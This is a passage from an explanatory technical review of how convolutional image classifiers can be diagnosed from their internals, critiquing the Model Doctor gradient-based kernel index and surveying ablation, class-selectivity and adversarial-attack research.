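# Using internal network structure to diagnose faults and adversarial inputs in CNN classifiers

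## What can be read inside a convolutional classifier, and what would count as a diagnosis?

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, is a machine-learning model that engineers use mainly to sort images into classes. A training procedure adjusts its weights, often millions of them, on labelled examples until most of its answers match the labels, so nobody writes its rules by hand. When the trained network labels a dog as a horse, it outputs the wrong label and a probability, but no reason for the error.

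*Model Doctor* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that automatically diagnoses and retrains image classifiers. The tool is based on two claims. The first is that each class depends on only a few specific kernels, the small learned filters in a CNN. The second is that adversarial inputs, images altered slightly to make the network misclassify them, are isolated in the network's feature space, while normal images lie in connected regions of it. If true, the first claim might make it possible to trace a wrong answer to particular kernels, and the second to detect an altered image from its position in feature space.

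### From pixels to class scores

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour images in ten classes. Each image, such as a photograph of a dog, is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers.

The first layer of a small CNN might have 16 kernels, each with 27 weights: a 3×3 patch for each of the three colours. The network slides each kernel across the image, and at every position it multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. Usually it then replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting grid is the kernel's feature map, or channel. A kernel with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right produces large values wherever the image goes from bright to dark, left to right.

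The next layer repeats the operation on feature maps instead of pixels. Each kernel spans all 16 maps from the layer below, so it has 3×3×16 = 144 weights, and it can respond to combinations such as a corner or a furry texture. Between layers, the network typically shrinks the maps, for example by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block, so one cell in a deep map summarises a large part of the picture. Each kernel produces one map, so Feng and colleagues treat a measurement on a map as a measurement on its kernel. This is convenient but slightly imprecise, because a deep map also depends on every layer beneath it, and a strange map therefore does not prove that its kernel is defective.

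Say the last convolutional layer has 64 kernels, each with an 8×8 map. In a *pooled linear head*, the network averages each map into a single number and computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the averages:

score for "dog" = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₆₄a₆₄

Here a₁ to a₆₄ are the averages, w₁ to w₆₄ are the weights for "dog", and b is a constant. The score is called a *logit*. A final step, the softmax, turns the ten logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If one class's logit is 1 higher than another's, its probability is about 2.7 times as large.

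The 64 averages are also the photograph's coordinates in a 64-dimensional *feature space*. The activations of any other layer define a feature space in the same way. Each class's weights form a vector in the final feature space. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) treat these vectors as class prototypes. They studied ten classifiers, five of them CNNs, trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. Comparing the vectors within each classifier, they found that visually related classes have similar ones.

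### What a gradient measures

A gradient is the change in a class score (logit) per unit change in one activation, which is a single number in a feature map. In the pooled head, it can be calculated with simple arithmetic. If map 17 has 64 cells and a weight of 0.64 in the "dog" logit, raising one cell by 1 raises the map's average by 1/64 and the logit by 0.64/64, so the gradient with respect to that cell is 0.01.

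A change to an activation in an earlier layer passes through all the later kernels and the steps that set negative values to zero. The backpropagation algorithm computes the combined effect for every activation in one backward pass. For these layers, the result depends on the image and holds only for small changes.

Feng and colleagues interpret a large gradient as marking the values that need to change least to move the class score most. Their correlation index, which sums the absolute gradients over a kernel's feature map, relies on this interpretation. But a gradient measures how quickly the score changes as a value changes, so in the pooled head, a map full of zeros can have a large gradient while adding nothing to the current image's score.

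### What can be wrong with a network

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines a bug as contamination in learning or prediction that leads to wrong outputs or error-causing associations. It sorts bugs by where they enter: the training data, the model's parameters, or the input at test time. This matters when searching inside a network for faults, because only some faults have a specific location there.

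Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, fired electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip that held the weights of four CNNs. Networks with floating-point weights lost almost all their accuracy after a single injected fault, because corrupted exponent bits produced values that are not valid numbers. A larger network, VGG-11, with weights stored as 8-bit integers, still classified around 70% of images correctly. Total collapse is easy to notice without any special method, so a diagnosis would be more useful when the damage is harder to detect because the network still mostly works.

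A classifier learns to rely on the background from its training images, and this reliance can involve any kernels that respond to sky, grass or water. To create an extreme case, Adebayo and colleagues trained a CNN to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network scored 97% on pictures of sky and bamboo that contained no animals.

Milder forms occur in ordinary networks. Bersch and colleagues cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled in the holes, and six models, two of them CNNs, still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. When they pasted objects onto backgrounds from less and less related classes, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points across 35 models. *Noise or Signal*, a 2020 study of image backgrounds, reports that adversarially chosen backgrounds caused errors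 up to 87.5% of the time on images whose foreground the model classified correctly. Whether this reliance on background is a fault depends on the use. Bersch and colleagues' models lost about 12 to 16 points on plain backgrounds, so the context helps on everyday photographs.

When a classifier fails because it had too little training data, there is no broken part to find. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, examined 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum posts and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. Insufficient training data came up 14 times in the interviews but never in the written material, which suggests that public bug records are not representative of the faults that occur.

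The same interviews revealed many mistakes in the training set-up, including a wrong learning rate (the size of each weight update), an unsuitable loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and unnormalised images. One developer had loaded the data with its dimensions in the wrong order, but the program still ran. Another found that changing the learning rate by a factor of ten or a hundred changed accuracy by up to 10 to 15%. Humbatova and colleagues point out that a network can be faulty even when its code has no bugs. *Deep4ge* (2026), a dataset of 14,227 training runs in seven fault categories, is based on a similar observation that such faults often appear only as silent symptoms during training.

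According to *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), most proposed tools for locating faults monitor the training run. A method that starts from the finished network has no record of training, and a bad learning rate leaves only indirect traces in the weights. Different faults can also produce the same symptom. In *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021), the accuracy of a network trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 (about 500 images) varied widely with the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and some settings made training diverge. If such a network performs poorly, the cause may be too little data, poor settings, or both.

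### When someone manipulates the image

An attacker creates an adversarial input by changing the image and leaving the network unchanged. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for resistance to such attacks, gives the usual definition, in which a perturbation succeeds if it belongs to a permitted set and makes the network's top class differ from the correct label. The permitted set should be small enough that the correct label still applies to the changed image.

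The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes a gradient of the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is, with respect to every colour value in the image. Each value then moves by the same small amount ε, upwards if that increases the loss and downwards if not:

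altered image = image + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

Many tiny changes to an input can have a large effect because they all push the output the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues show this for a single weighted sum of n inputs with weights of average size m. Changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, weights averaging 0.01 in size and ε of about 0.03, the shift is close to 1, although each value changes by only about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero because its pushes tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore attribute the weakness to trained networks being nearly linear. In that sense, the susceptibility is a general property of the network rather than the result of a damaged component.

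FGSM takes one step and is designed for speed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it was never meant to find the smallest effective change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In the version Mądry, Makelov and colleagues describe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the attacker starts from a random point near the image, then repeatedly computes the gradient, takes a small signed step and pulls back any value that has moved beyond the limit. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained to withstand attacks, correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% of images attacked with FGSM and 45.8% of those attacked with 20 steps of PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. Feng and colleagues used only FGSM images in the experiment behind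 their isolation claim.

The limit on the change is called the *perturbation budget*. For CIFAR-10 it is usually 8/255, which means the attacker may shift each colour value by at most 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Croce and colleagues fixed this budget for their CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still uses it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models on that leaderboard. The best classified 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% of clean images.

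*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack, the benchmark's standard set of attacks, is unrealistically strong at a perturbation budget of 8/255. It also argues that even simple detectors get close to perfect scores against AutoAttack at this budget, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. A high detection score at 8/255 may therefore be due in large part to the size of the perturbation.

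### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a suspicion score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Here are ten images, five adversarial and five clean, in order of score:

| Score | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | adv. | adv. | adv. | clean | adv. | clean | adv. | clean | clean | clean |

If the alarm goes off at 5 or above, the detector flags four of the five adversarial images, a *true-positive rate* of 80%, and one of the five clean images, a *false-positive rate* of 20%. Raising the threshold to 7 removes the false positive but lowers the true-positive rate to 60%.

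The *AUC* doesn't depend on a threshold. If every adversarial image is paired with every clean one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the adversarial image has the higher score. Here that is 22 of 25 pairs, or 88%; guessing would give 50%. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it can make them look better than they are. If 10 images in 10,000 are adversarial, the detector with its threshold at 5 would catch about 8 of them and raise 1,998 false alarms.

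### Three strengths of diagnosis

People use "diagnosis" for findings of very different strength. The weakest is an *accompanying signal*, an internal number that tends to be unusual when the network errs. A *located cause* goes further and identifies a kernel, a region of the image or a training example as the source of the error. A *confirmed cause* requires an intervention showing that changing only the suspected source removes the error, while a comparable change elsewhere does not.

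Suppose the bird-and-dog network labels a bird in a bamboo grove as a dog. Unusual activations on that image would be a signal that accompanies the error. A pixel gradient map that is brightest on the bamboo would locate a cause. Pasting the same bird onto new backgrounds would confirm that cause if the network labeled it "bird" against sky but still "dog" against different bamboo.

A method that locates one kind of fault does not necessarily locate another. The pixel maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested closely matched the planted background, with similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. The same methods were of little use for mislabelled training images, because the map for an image looked much the same whether the network had learned it with the right or the wrong label.

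A detector of adversarial inputs needs only a signal that accompanies attacks, because it can flag an image without explaining why the attack worked. Repairing a network requires locating the cause of the fault. Researchers can check a located cause most easily when they have planted the fault themselves, but planted faults may not resemble real ones. *torchtest2* (2026), which tests a fault-checking tool on planted faults, cites earlier work in which only a minority of the faults in five benchmarks met the conditions for realism.

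*Model Doctor* does not confirm what causes classification errors. Feng and colleagues retrained their classifiers and report higher accuracy, but that improvement does not show which defect the retraining removed. They suggest that the remaining errors may come from hard images that rely on other kernels, too little training data, or a poor fit to the data, and they leave identifying the actual causes to future work.

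## How does the kernel-correlation index work, and what does it measure?

Feng and colleagues use their correlation index to measure how strongly each class depends on each kernel. Diagrams of this index are their evidence that each class depends on few kernels, and they also use the index in their retraining stage. In the last convolutional layer of many common networks, however, the index can be just the absolute value of a weight, which anyone could look up without running the network on any images.

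### Computing the index

In a layer of 64 kernels with 8×8 maps, one backward pass gives the gradient of the "dog" score with respect to each of the 4,096 cells. Feng and colleagues drop the minus signs and add up the 64 values that belong to each map:

index of kernel k for "dog" = sum over all cells of map k of |gradient of the "dog" score|

This gives one number per kernel. Because the index sums absolute values, opposing effects cannot cancel. If one cell has a gradient of +0.3, another has −0.3 and the rest have zero, the index is 0.6, even though raising both cells by the same small amount would leave the score unchanged.

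The gradient from a single image can be erratic, since a small change in an activation may switch a later unit on or off and make the gradient jump. To reduce the influence of inaccurate features, Feng and colleagues add random noise from a fixed interval around zero to the feature map, recompute the index, and average over ten noisy copies. They then average over about 100 training images of the class, chosen because the network classifies them with high confidence. A class's profile in one layer therefore comes from about 1,000 gradient calculations. The class supposedly depends on the kernels with high averages.

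### The sparsity diagrams

The main diagram is for GoogLeNet, a 2014 CNN, on CIFAR-10. Each cell pairs a class with a kernel in the last layer, and its colour shows the index summed over 100 images that the network classified with more than 90% confidence. Each class has a few bright cells and many dark ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that a class is correlated only with "sparse and specific" kernels.

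Their supplement has similar diagrams for other networks on CIFAR-10, all of which they describe as sparse. It also has diagrams for different layers of GoogLeNet, where bright cells become rarer with depth. They attribute this to shallow layers holding basic features and deep layers holding more meaningful ones. They also compared the diagram for one confidently classified image with the average for its class and found the two almost the same, which they take as further proof that the class depends on specific kernels.

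All these comparisons are visual. Feng and colleagues don't count the bright kernels or say how dark a cell must be for its kernel to count as irrelevant, and they have no baseline showing what the diagram would look like if classes had no special kernels.

### The index at the last layer

GoogLeNet normally ends in a pooling layer followed by a linear layer. For this structure, a few lines of algebra give the exact index, but *Model Doctor* does not include the calculation.

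Let each map have H rows and W columns, so HW cells. Write b_n for the constant in the logit of class n, and w_nk for the weight that connects kernel k to that class. Then:

logit of class n = b_n + Σₖ w_nk · (sum of the cells in map k) / HW

Raising any one cell of map k by 1 raises the logit by w_nk/HW, so every cell has the same gradient. The index adds up HW copies of its absolute value:

index = HW · |w_nk| / HW = |w_nk|

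The formula no longer depends on the image. It doesn't depend on the noise either, because adding noise to a map changes its values but not the rate at which the logit changes with them. All 1,000 gradient calculations for a class therefore return the same numbers, which are already stored in the network's final layer.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proved the core of this result before the index existed, in an appendix to *Grad-CAM*, which introduced a popular method for drawing heat maps of the image regions that support a class. They showed that, with a pooled linear head, the signed gradients over a feature map add up to the class weight. The correlation index differs only in taking absolute values and adding noise, so at this layer it keeps the weight's size but loses its sign.

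### A worked example

An example network has four kernels in its last layer, with weights for "dog" of 2.0, 0.1, −1.5 and 0. If the maps are 2×2, each cell of the third map has a gradient of −1.5/4 = −0.375, and the absolute values of its four gradients add up to 1.5. The table gives each kernel's index and the average activation of its map on two photographs. The *contribution* is the weight times that average, which is the amount the kernel adds to the logit.

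| Kernel | Weight for "dog" | Index | Average, photo A | Contribution, photo A | Average, photo B | Contribution, photo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12 | 1.2 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

With the constant set to zero, the "dog" logit is 1.9 for photo A and −0.6 for photo B, but the index is the same for both. Kernel 3, which might respond to hooves, for example, has the second-highest index even though a stronger response from it lowers the "dog" logit. The class depends on this kernel in that changing its map changes the score, but someone looking for evidence in favour of "dog" would be misled.

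Kernel 2 has an index of only 0.1, yet it contributes more than any other kernel on both photographs because its map holds large values. The index measures the effect of one unit of activation, and maps can differ in scale. With the usual step that sets negative values to zero, multiplying kernel 1's weights and bias by 10 would make its map ten times as large. Dividing its weights in the final layer by 10 would then restore every logit exactly, but its index for "dog" would fall from 2.0 to 0.2. A dark cell in a sparsity diagram may therefore belong to an important kernel whose map has a large scale.

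Class activation mapping (CAM) avoids both problems because it uses the activation and keeps the sign. According to *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), CAM multiplies each kernel's activation map by that kernel's weight for the class, then adds the results cell by cell. The heat map's average equals the class logit minus its bias term, so each kernel's share of the map corresponds to its contribution to the logit.

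How much the sign matters depends on the task. When Selvaraju and colleagues used absolute gradients in Grad-CAM, the error in locating objects in ImageNet photographs fell slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%. They caution that the maps looked a bit worse and that most of these photographs contain only one class, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method tells classes apart.

*CNN LEGO* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to *Model Doctor* with several of the same authors, kept only the positive gradients. It compared three versions of the index by using each one to compress a VGG-16 network, removing the parts that the index marked as unimportant. Accuracy was 91.34% with positive gradients, 87.76% with absolute values and 32.30% with negative gradients. The compressed networks also differed in size, so the sign of the gradients may not explain the whole gap, but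 the result suggests that absolute values mix helpful kernels with unhelpful ones.

### What this means for the diagrams

If the GoogLeNet diagram uses logits and the maps that enter the pooling step, it shows only the absolute values of the final layer's weights. Any image, even one of a teapot or random pixels, would then give the same "dog" profile, so the agreement between one image and the class average would not be evidence of how the network processes dogs.

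Sparsity would also be a property of the weights, and a diagram can make ordinary weights look sparse. Suppose we draw 1,000 weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero and colour each by its absolute size relative to the largest. The largest will typically be a little over three times the standard deviation, so roughly nine in ten weights will be less than half as bright as the brightest. The diagram would have a few bright cells and many dark ones even though the network is untrained. Trained weights may well be more concentrated than this, but to show it we would have to count the bright cells and compare the result with the count for random weights.

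In SqueezeNet, one of the 16 networks that Feng and colleagues retrained, sparsity in the last layer comes from the design. The standard version has no final linear layer. Its last convolutional layer has one kernel per class, and the average of each kernel's feature map is the logit for that class. The index is therefore 1 for a class's own kernel and 0 for all the others, regardless of how well the network has learned.

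More seriously, under the conditions above, comparing index profiles cannot reveal why the network mislabeled an image. If the network labels a dog correctly and also labels a horse "dog", every kernel has the same index for "dog" in both cases, so the horse's profile looks no different from the usual "dog" profile. This matters because Feng and colleagues by default apply their retraining penalty on unusual kernels only to the last convolutional layer.

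They also use the gradients to look for reliance on the background, by adding the absolute gradients of all kernels at each position and overlaying the result on the photograph. With a pooled linear head and logits, every position in the last layer has the same gradient, so the overlay there would be uniform. But some low-confidence images in the published overlays have bright patches on the background, so these maps must come from an earlier layer or from a set-up in which one of the conditions does not hold.

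### If the score is a probability

One condition is that the score must be a logit. Feng and colleagues call it the "class score", which suggests a logit, but Hu and colleagues describe the same method as using the derivative of the predicted probability. The softmax brings the image back into the result. Let p_n be the probability of class n, and let w̄_k be the average of kernel k's weights over all classes, with each class counting in proportion to its probability. For a pooled linear head, the index becomes:

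index = p_n · |w_nk − w̄_k|

The image now affects the index, but only through the class probabilities, so two different dog photographs with the same probabilities have the same profile. The noise has a small effect because it shifts the averages and therefore the probabilities.

When a single rival class r has all the remaining probability, the formula simplifies to p_n(1 − p_n) · |w_nk − w_rk|, so a kernel's index is proportional to the size of the difference between its weights for the two classes. Suppose the four kernels from the example have weights of 2.0, −0.4, 0.5 and 3.0 for "horse", and the network gives "dog" 90% and "horse" 10%. The index for "dog" is then 0, 0.045, 0.18 and 0.27. Kernel 1 had the highest index under logits and now has the lowest, because it raises both logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kernel 4, whose weight for "dog" is zero, has the highest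 because it is strong evidence for "horse".

The two versions can disagree this much because adding the same amount to every logit of an image doesn't change the probabilities. For example, adding 5 to kernel 2's weight for every class changes all the logits equally, but it raises the logit version of the index for "dog" from 0.1 to 5.1. Weight decay discourages such shifts in the weights, so the problem is probably smaller in networks trained with it.

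When the index uses probabilities, it also depends heavily on confidence. The factor p_n(1 − p_n) is 0.25 at 50% confidence, 0.09 at 90%, and about 0.01 at 99%, so an image at 90% counts about nine times as much in a sum over images as one at 99%. A misclassified image may therefore have an unusually high index simply because the network was unsure, which the output probability already shows.

This version could explain why Feng and colleagues found the diagram for a single image "almost the same" as the class average rather than identical. Images that the network confidently assigns to one class often have the same runner-up classes, so their profiles would have nearly the same shape. The algebra therefore predicts a near match for a pooled linear head with either kind of score.

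### Where the calculation fails

The maps must also come after the activation step, which sets negative values to zero, and feed the pooling step directly. Feng and colleagues include the activation in their definition of a feature map, so their maps meet the first of these conditions. If someone took the maps before activation, cells with negative values would have a gradient of zero. The index would then be |w_nk| times the share of positive cells, so it would vary somewhat between images. ResNet-50 is a less clear case because it adds the output of its last kernels to a signal that bypasses them, and only then applies the activation. No final map therefore belongs to one of these kernels alone.

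AlexNet and VGG-16, in their usual form, have no pooled linear head at all. Between the last feature maps and the class scores they have further layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of all its inputs and normally passes it on only if it is positive. With one such hidden layer, the gradient at a cell is:

gradient = sum over active hidden units of (weight from the cell to the unit) × (weight from the unit to the class)

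Different images activate different hidden units, so the gradient can change from image to image and from cell to cell. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that some architectures have no single weight connecting a feature map to a class, so engineers must alter and retrain those networks to use CAM. The same reasoning applies to earlier layers of any CNN, including GoogLeNet.

The index can test the claim about few kernels in these layers, because different images don't automatically produce similar profiles there. If 100 dog photographs produce similar profiles in VGG-16, they probably activate many of the same hidden units. The supplement's diagrams for GoogLeNet's earlier layers are therefore more informative than the one for its last layer, although they still lack a count or a baseline and still have the problem of scale.

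Hu and colleagues trained VGG-16 on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and drew diagrams for its thirteenth convolutional layer and for a linear layer, using 100 images per class, each classified with more than 90% confidence. Each class had a few bright kernels, and single images had almost the same bright kernels as their class. However, keeping only positive gradients makes a diagram darker by design. In a pooled linear head with logits, it would set the index of every kernel with a negative weight to zero.

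They also found kernels that were bright for several classes at once, and this sharing was more complicated in shallower layers. Even when a class depends on few kernels, other classes may depend on them too, so damage to a shared kernel could affect several classes.

Related work has moved towards measures that take the activation into account. *Model LEGO*, a later version of the *CNN LEGO* approach, extracts the parts of a CNN that serve a given task by their "relative contribution". *ViT-Calibrator* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2023) extended the claim to vision transformers. These models process an image as a set of patches and often collect the information for the final decision in a list of numbers called the class token. *ViT-Calibrator* used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units of each earlier layer so that the total stays the same.

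Chen and colleagues examined ten ImageNet classes, using 100 confidently classified images for each. They again found that only a few positions in the last layer's class token were relevant to each class, and that these positions were consistent across images. In a plain linear head, this kind of measure would multiply each position's weight by its activation, so consistency across images would reflect the activations as well as the weights. The result supports the general idea of sparse class features, but it concerns a different architecture and does not show that a CNN's classes depend on few kernels.

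## Do other measurements and ablations confirm that a class rests on few kernels?

If a class depends on few kernels, switching off those kernels should ruin the network's accuracy on that class, while switching off the same number of others should have little effect. Feng and colleagues' diagrams don't test this. Other researchers have done so by switching off kernels, a method called ablation, in networks with hundreds of kernels per layer. Some have also measured how strongly kernels respond to each class, or trained networks in which hardly any kernel favours a class. The results depend a lot on the layer and on whether accuracy is measured for one class or across all classes.

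### Class selectivity

Class selectivity, unlike the correlation index, depends only on how strongly a kernel responds to real images. To calculate it, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, average each feature map into one number and then average that number over all test images of a class. If μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes, then:

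selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A kernel whose map averages 4 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 3/5, or 0.6. A value of 0 means the average response is the same for every class, and 1 means the kernel responds to only one class. Multiplying the whole map by 10 doesn't change its selectivity, so this measure doesn't have the correlation index's problem with scale. But it doesn't account for the weights that come after the map, so a kernel can have a selectivity of 1 and no effect on any class score.

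A kernel that serves several classes can still have high selectivity. Suppose a kernel in a 1,000-class network responds equally to ten breeds of dog and to nothing else. Its average response over the other 999 classes is tiny because 990 of them contribute zero, so its selectivity is 0.98. Morcos and colleagues note a different limitation. A kernel with a little information about every class gets a low score, so they repeated their analysis with mutual information, which also picks up information about several classes, and got similar results.

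Morcos and colleagues set the feature map of one kernel at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. If classification depended mainly on class-selective kernels, removing them should have caused the most damage. In an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428, so removing selective kernels tended to do less damage. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective kernels again did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The researchers concluded that class selectivity is a poor predictor of a kernel's importance and that highly selective kernels might be harmful.

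### Removing one unit and scoring each class

That experiment measured damage over all classes together. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured accuracy on each class separately, using AlexNet and ResNet-18 trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of places.

One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in this layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

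These numbers are consistent because every class has the same number of validation images, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. A drop of 0.2 points in that average is a total of roughly 73 points across the classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. If removing a unit lowered every class's accuracy by 0.5 points, overall accuracy would also fall by 0.5 points, more than twice the drop from removing the bed unit, but no class would be seriously harmed.

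In the AlexNet trained on places, Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to whichever class suffered most.

Selectivity is less reliable for predicting which class an ablation will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of the network from different random starting points. They fitted a simple model to units from three copies, predicting the most harmed class from a unit's selectivity for every class. On units from the other two copies, the model was right 38% of the time. This is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but a diagnosis based on these predictions would still name the wrong class for most units.

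They also compared removing individual units with removing random directions in the layer's feature space, each of which mixes all the units. Removing random directions did less damage to individual classes. This supports looking for classes in single kernels, at least in the last convolutional layers they tested.

### Removing groups of units

For each class, Zhou and colleagues also removed units from the same AlexNet layer one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal lowered that class's accuracy most. On average, the class's accuracy fell by about 28 points after five units were removed and by more than 40 after ten. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

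The 40-point figure is probably too high. Zhou and colleagues describe only one validation set, so they apparently chose the units on the same images they used for scoring. Removing an irrelevant unit might still change the answer on four of a class's 200 images, with each change equally likely to introduce an error or correct one. For one unit in sixteen, all four changes would be errors, and removing the unit would lower the class's measured accuracy by 2 points. AlexNet's last convolutional layer normally has 256 units, so about sixteen would show this drop by chance, and removing ten of them together could lower accuracy by as much as 20 points. The random baseline doesn't correct for this because its units weren't chosen for the damage their removal did. A fairer test would choose the units on half of the images and score them on the other half.

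The results for single units are much more reliable. A loss of 23 points is 46 of the 200 youth hostel images, too many to explain by a few chance changes. The damaged classes also match what the unit responds to.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports a similar experiment on a layer of 512 units in a scene classifier. Here the score for "ski resort" comes from a two-way test in which guessing gives 50%:

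| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (two-way) | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the 20 units most important for ski resorts, the network could barely tell ski resorts from other scenes, though it classified scenes in general almost as well as before. With only those 20 units, it still recognised most ski resorts but failed at nearly everything else. Other classes also depended on few units. When the researchers removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average.

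### Training networks without selective kernels

Ablation can miss important information when several kernels carry it, because removing any one of them changes little. The later layers have also adapted to each kernel's presence, so the damage from removing a kernel shows that this network relies on it, but a different network might work without any such kernel.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity during training instead. They added a term to the loss:

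new loss = usual classification loss − α · mean selectivity

The mean covers the convolutional layers and weights them equally. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The effect grows with |α|.

Penalising selectivity did little harm to accuracy. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12, with about the same accuracy as no penalty. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty could cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 percentage points. At the resulting mean selectivity of about 0.01, a typical kernel responds only about 2% more strongly to the class that activates it most than to the others. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy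 at every strength tested, and at the strongest setting ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

Penalizing selectivity in single kernels could shift it into mixtures of kernels, so Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective mixtures. Averaged over the layers, the selectivity of these mixtures also fell as the penalty grew, so it had not simply shifted from single kernels into mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it hardly changed. Those layers apparently still held the information that separates the classes, spread over many kernels.

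These experiments applied the penalty throughout training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) varied when the penalty began. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and tracked selectivity in the network's four successive groups of layers. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (the first pass through the training images). Over the next few epochs it fell in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

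Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the first three groups only. A strong penalty from the start of training clearly reduced the network's accuracy, but the same penalty did little harm if it started after the first epoch. They therefore describe the selective kernels in the early and middle layers of a trained network as remnants of early training.

They also removed kernels from ten finished networks, starting with the most selective. In the first three groups this did less damage than removing kernels in random order, but in the last group it did more. Morcos and colleagues found no such effect in late layers, but they removed only one kernel at a time. This may explain the difference, because removing kernels cumulatively can reveal a dependence that duplicates would otherwise hide.

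Penalising selectivity during training shows whether a network needs selective kernels to be accurate, and mostly it does not. Ablation cannot show this, but it does show which kernels a particular trained network uses, which is the information needed to diagnose that network. The training experiments also test Feng and colleagues' claim only indirectly. A kernel with low selectivity can still have a large weight for one class, so a class could depend on few kernels even in a network with little selectivity.

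Still, the experiments show that a diagnostic tool cannot rely on a network having strongly selective kernels, since networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in selectivity. Ordinary training choices also matter. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, lowered selectivity in Morcos and colleagues' networks. Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, randomly silencing half of its kernels at each training step. Overall accuracy fell by 2%, and removing a single unit from that layer afterwards reduced accuracy on any one class far less than it did without dropout.

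### Measuring contributions

Selectivity uses a kernel's responses, and the correlation index uses its downstream effect. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) combines responses and effects in a method called CODEC. It first calculates how much each channel adds to or subtracts from the image's highest logit.

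In layers before the pooled linear head, a single gradient can be a misleading measure of an activation's contribution to a score, because it changes with the activations. Suppose a score rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, although the activation has raised the score by 1.

Integrated gradients, the technique that Melander and colleagues use, solves this by moving gradually from a baseline image, for example a blank one, to the real photograph. They take ten steps and add up the effects along the way:

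contribution of a cell ≈ sum over the steps of (gradient × change in the cell's activation)

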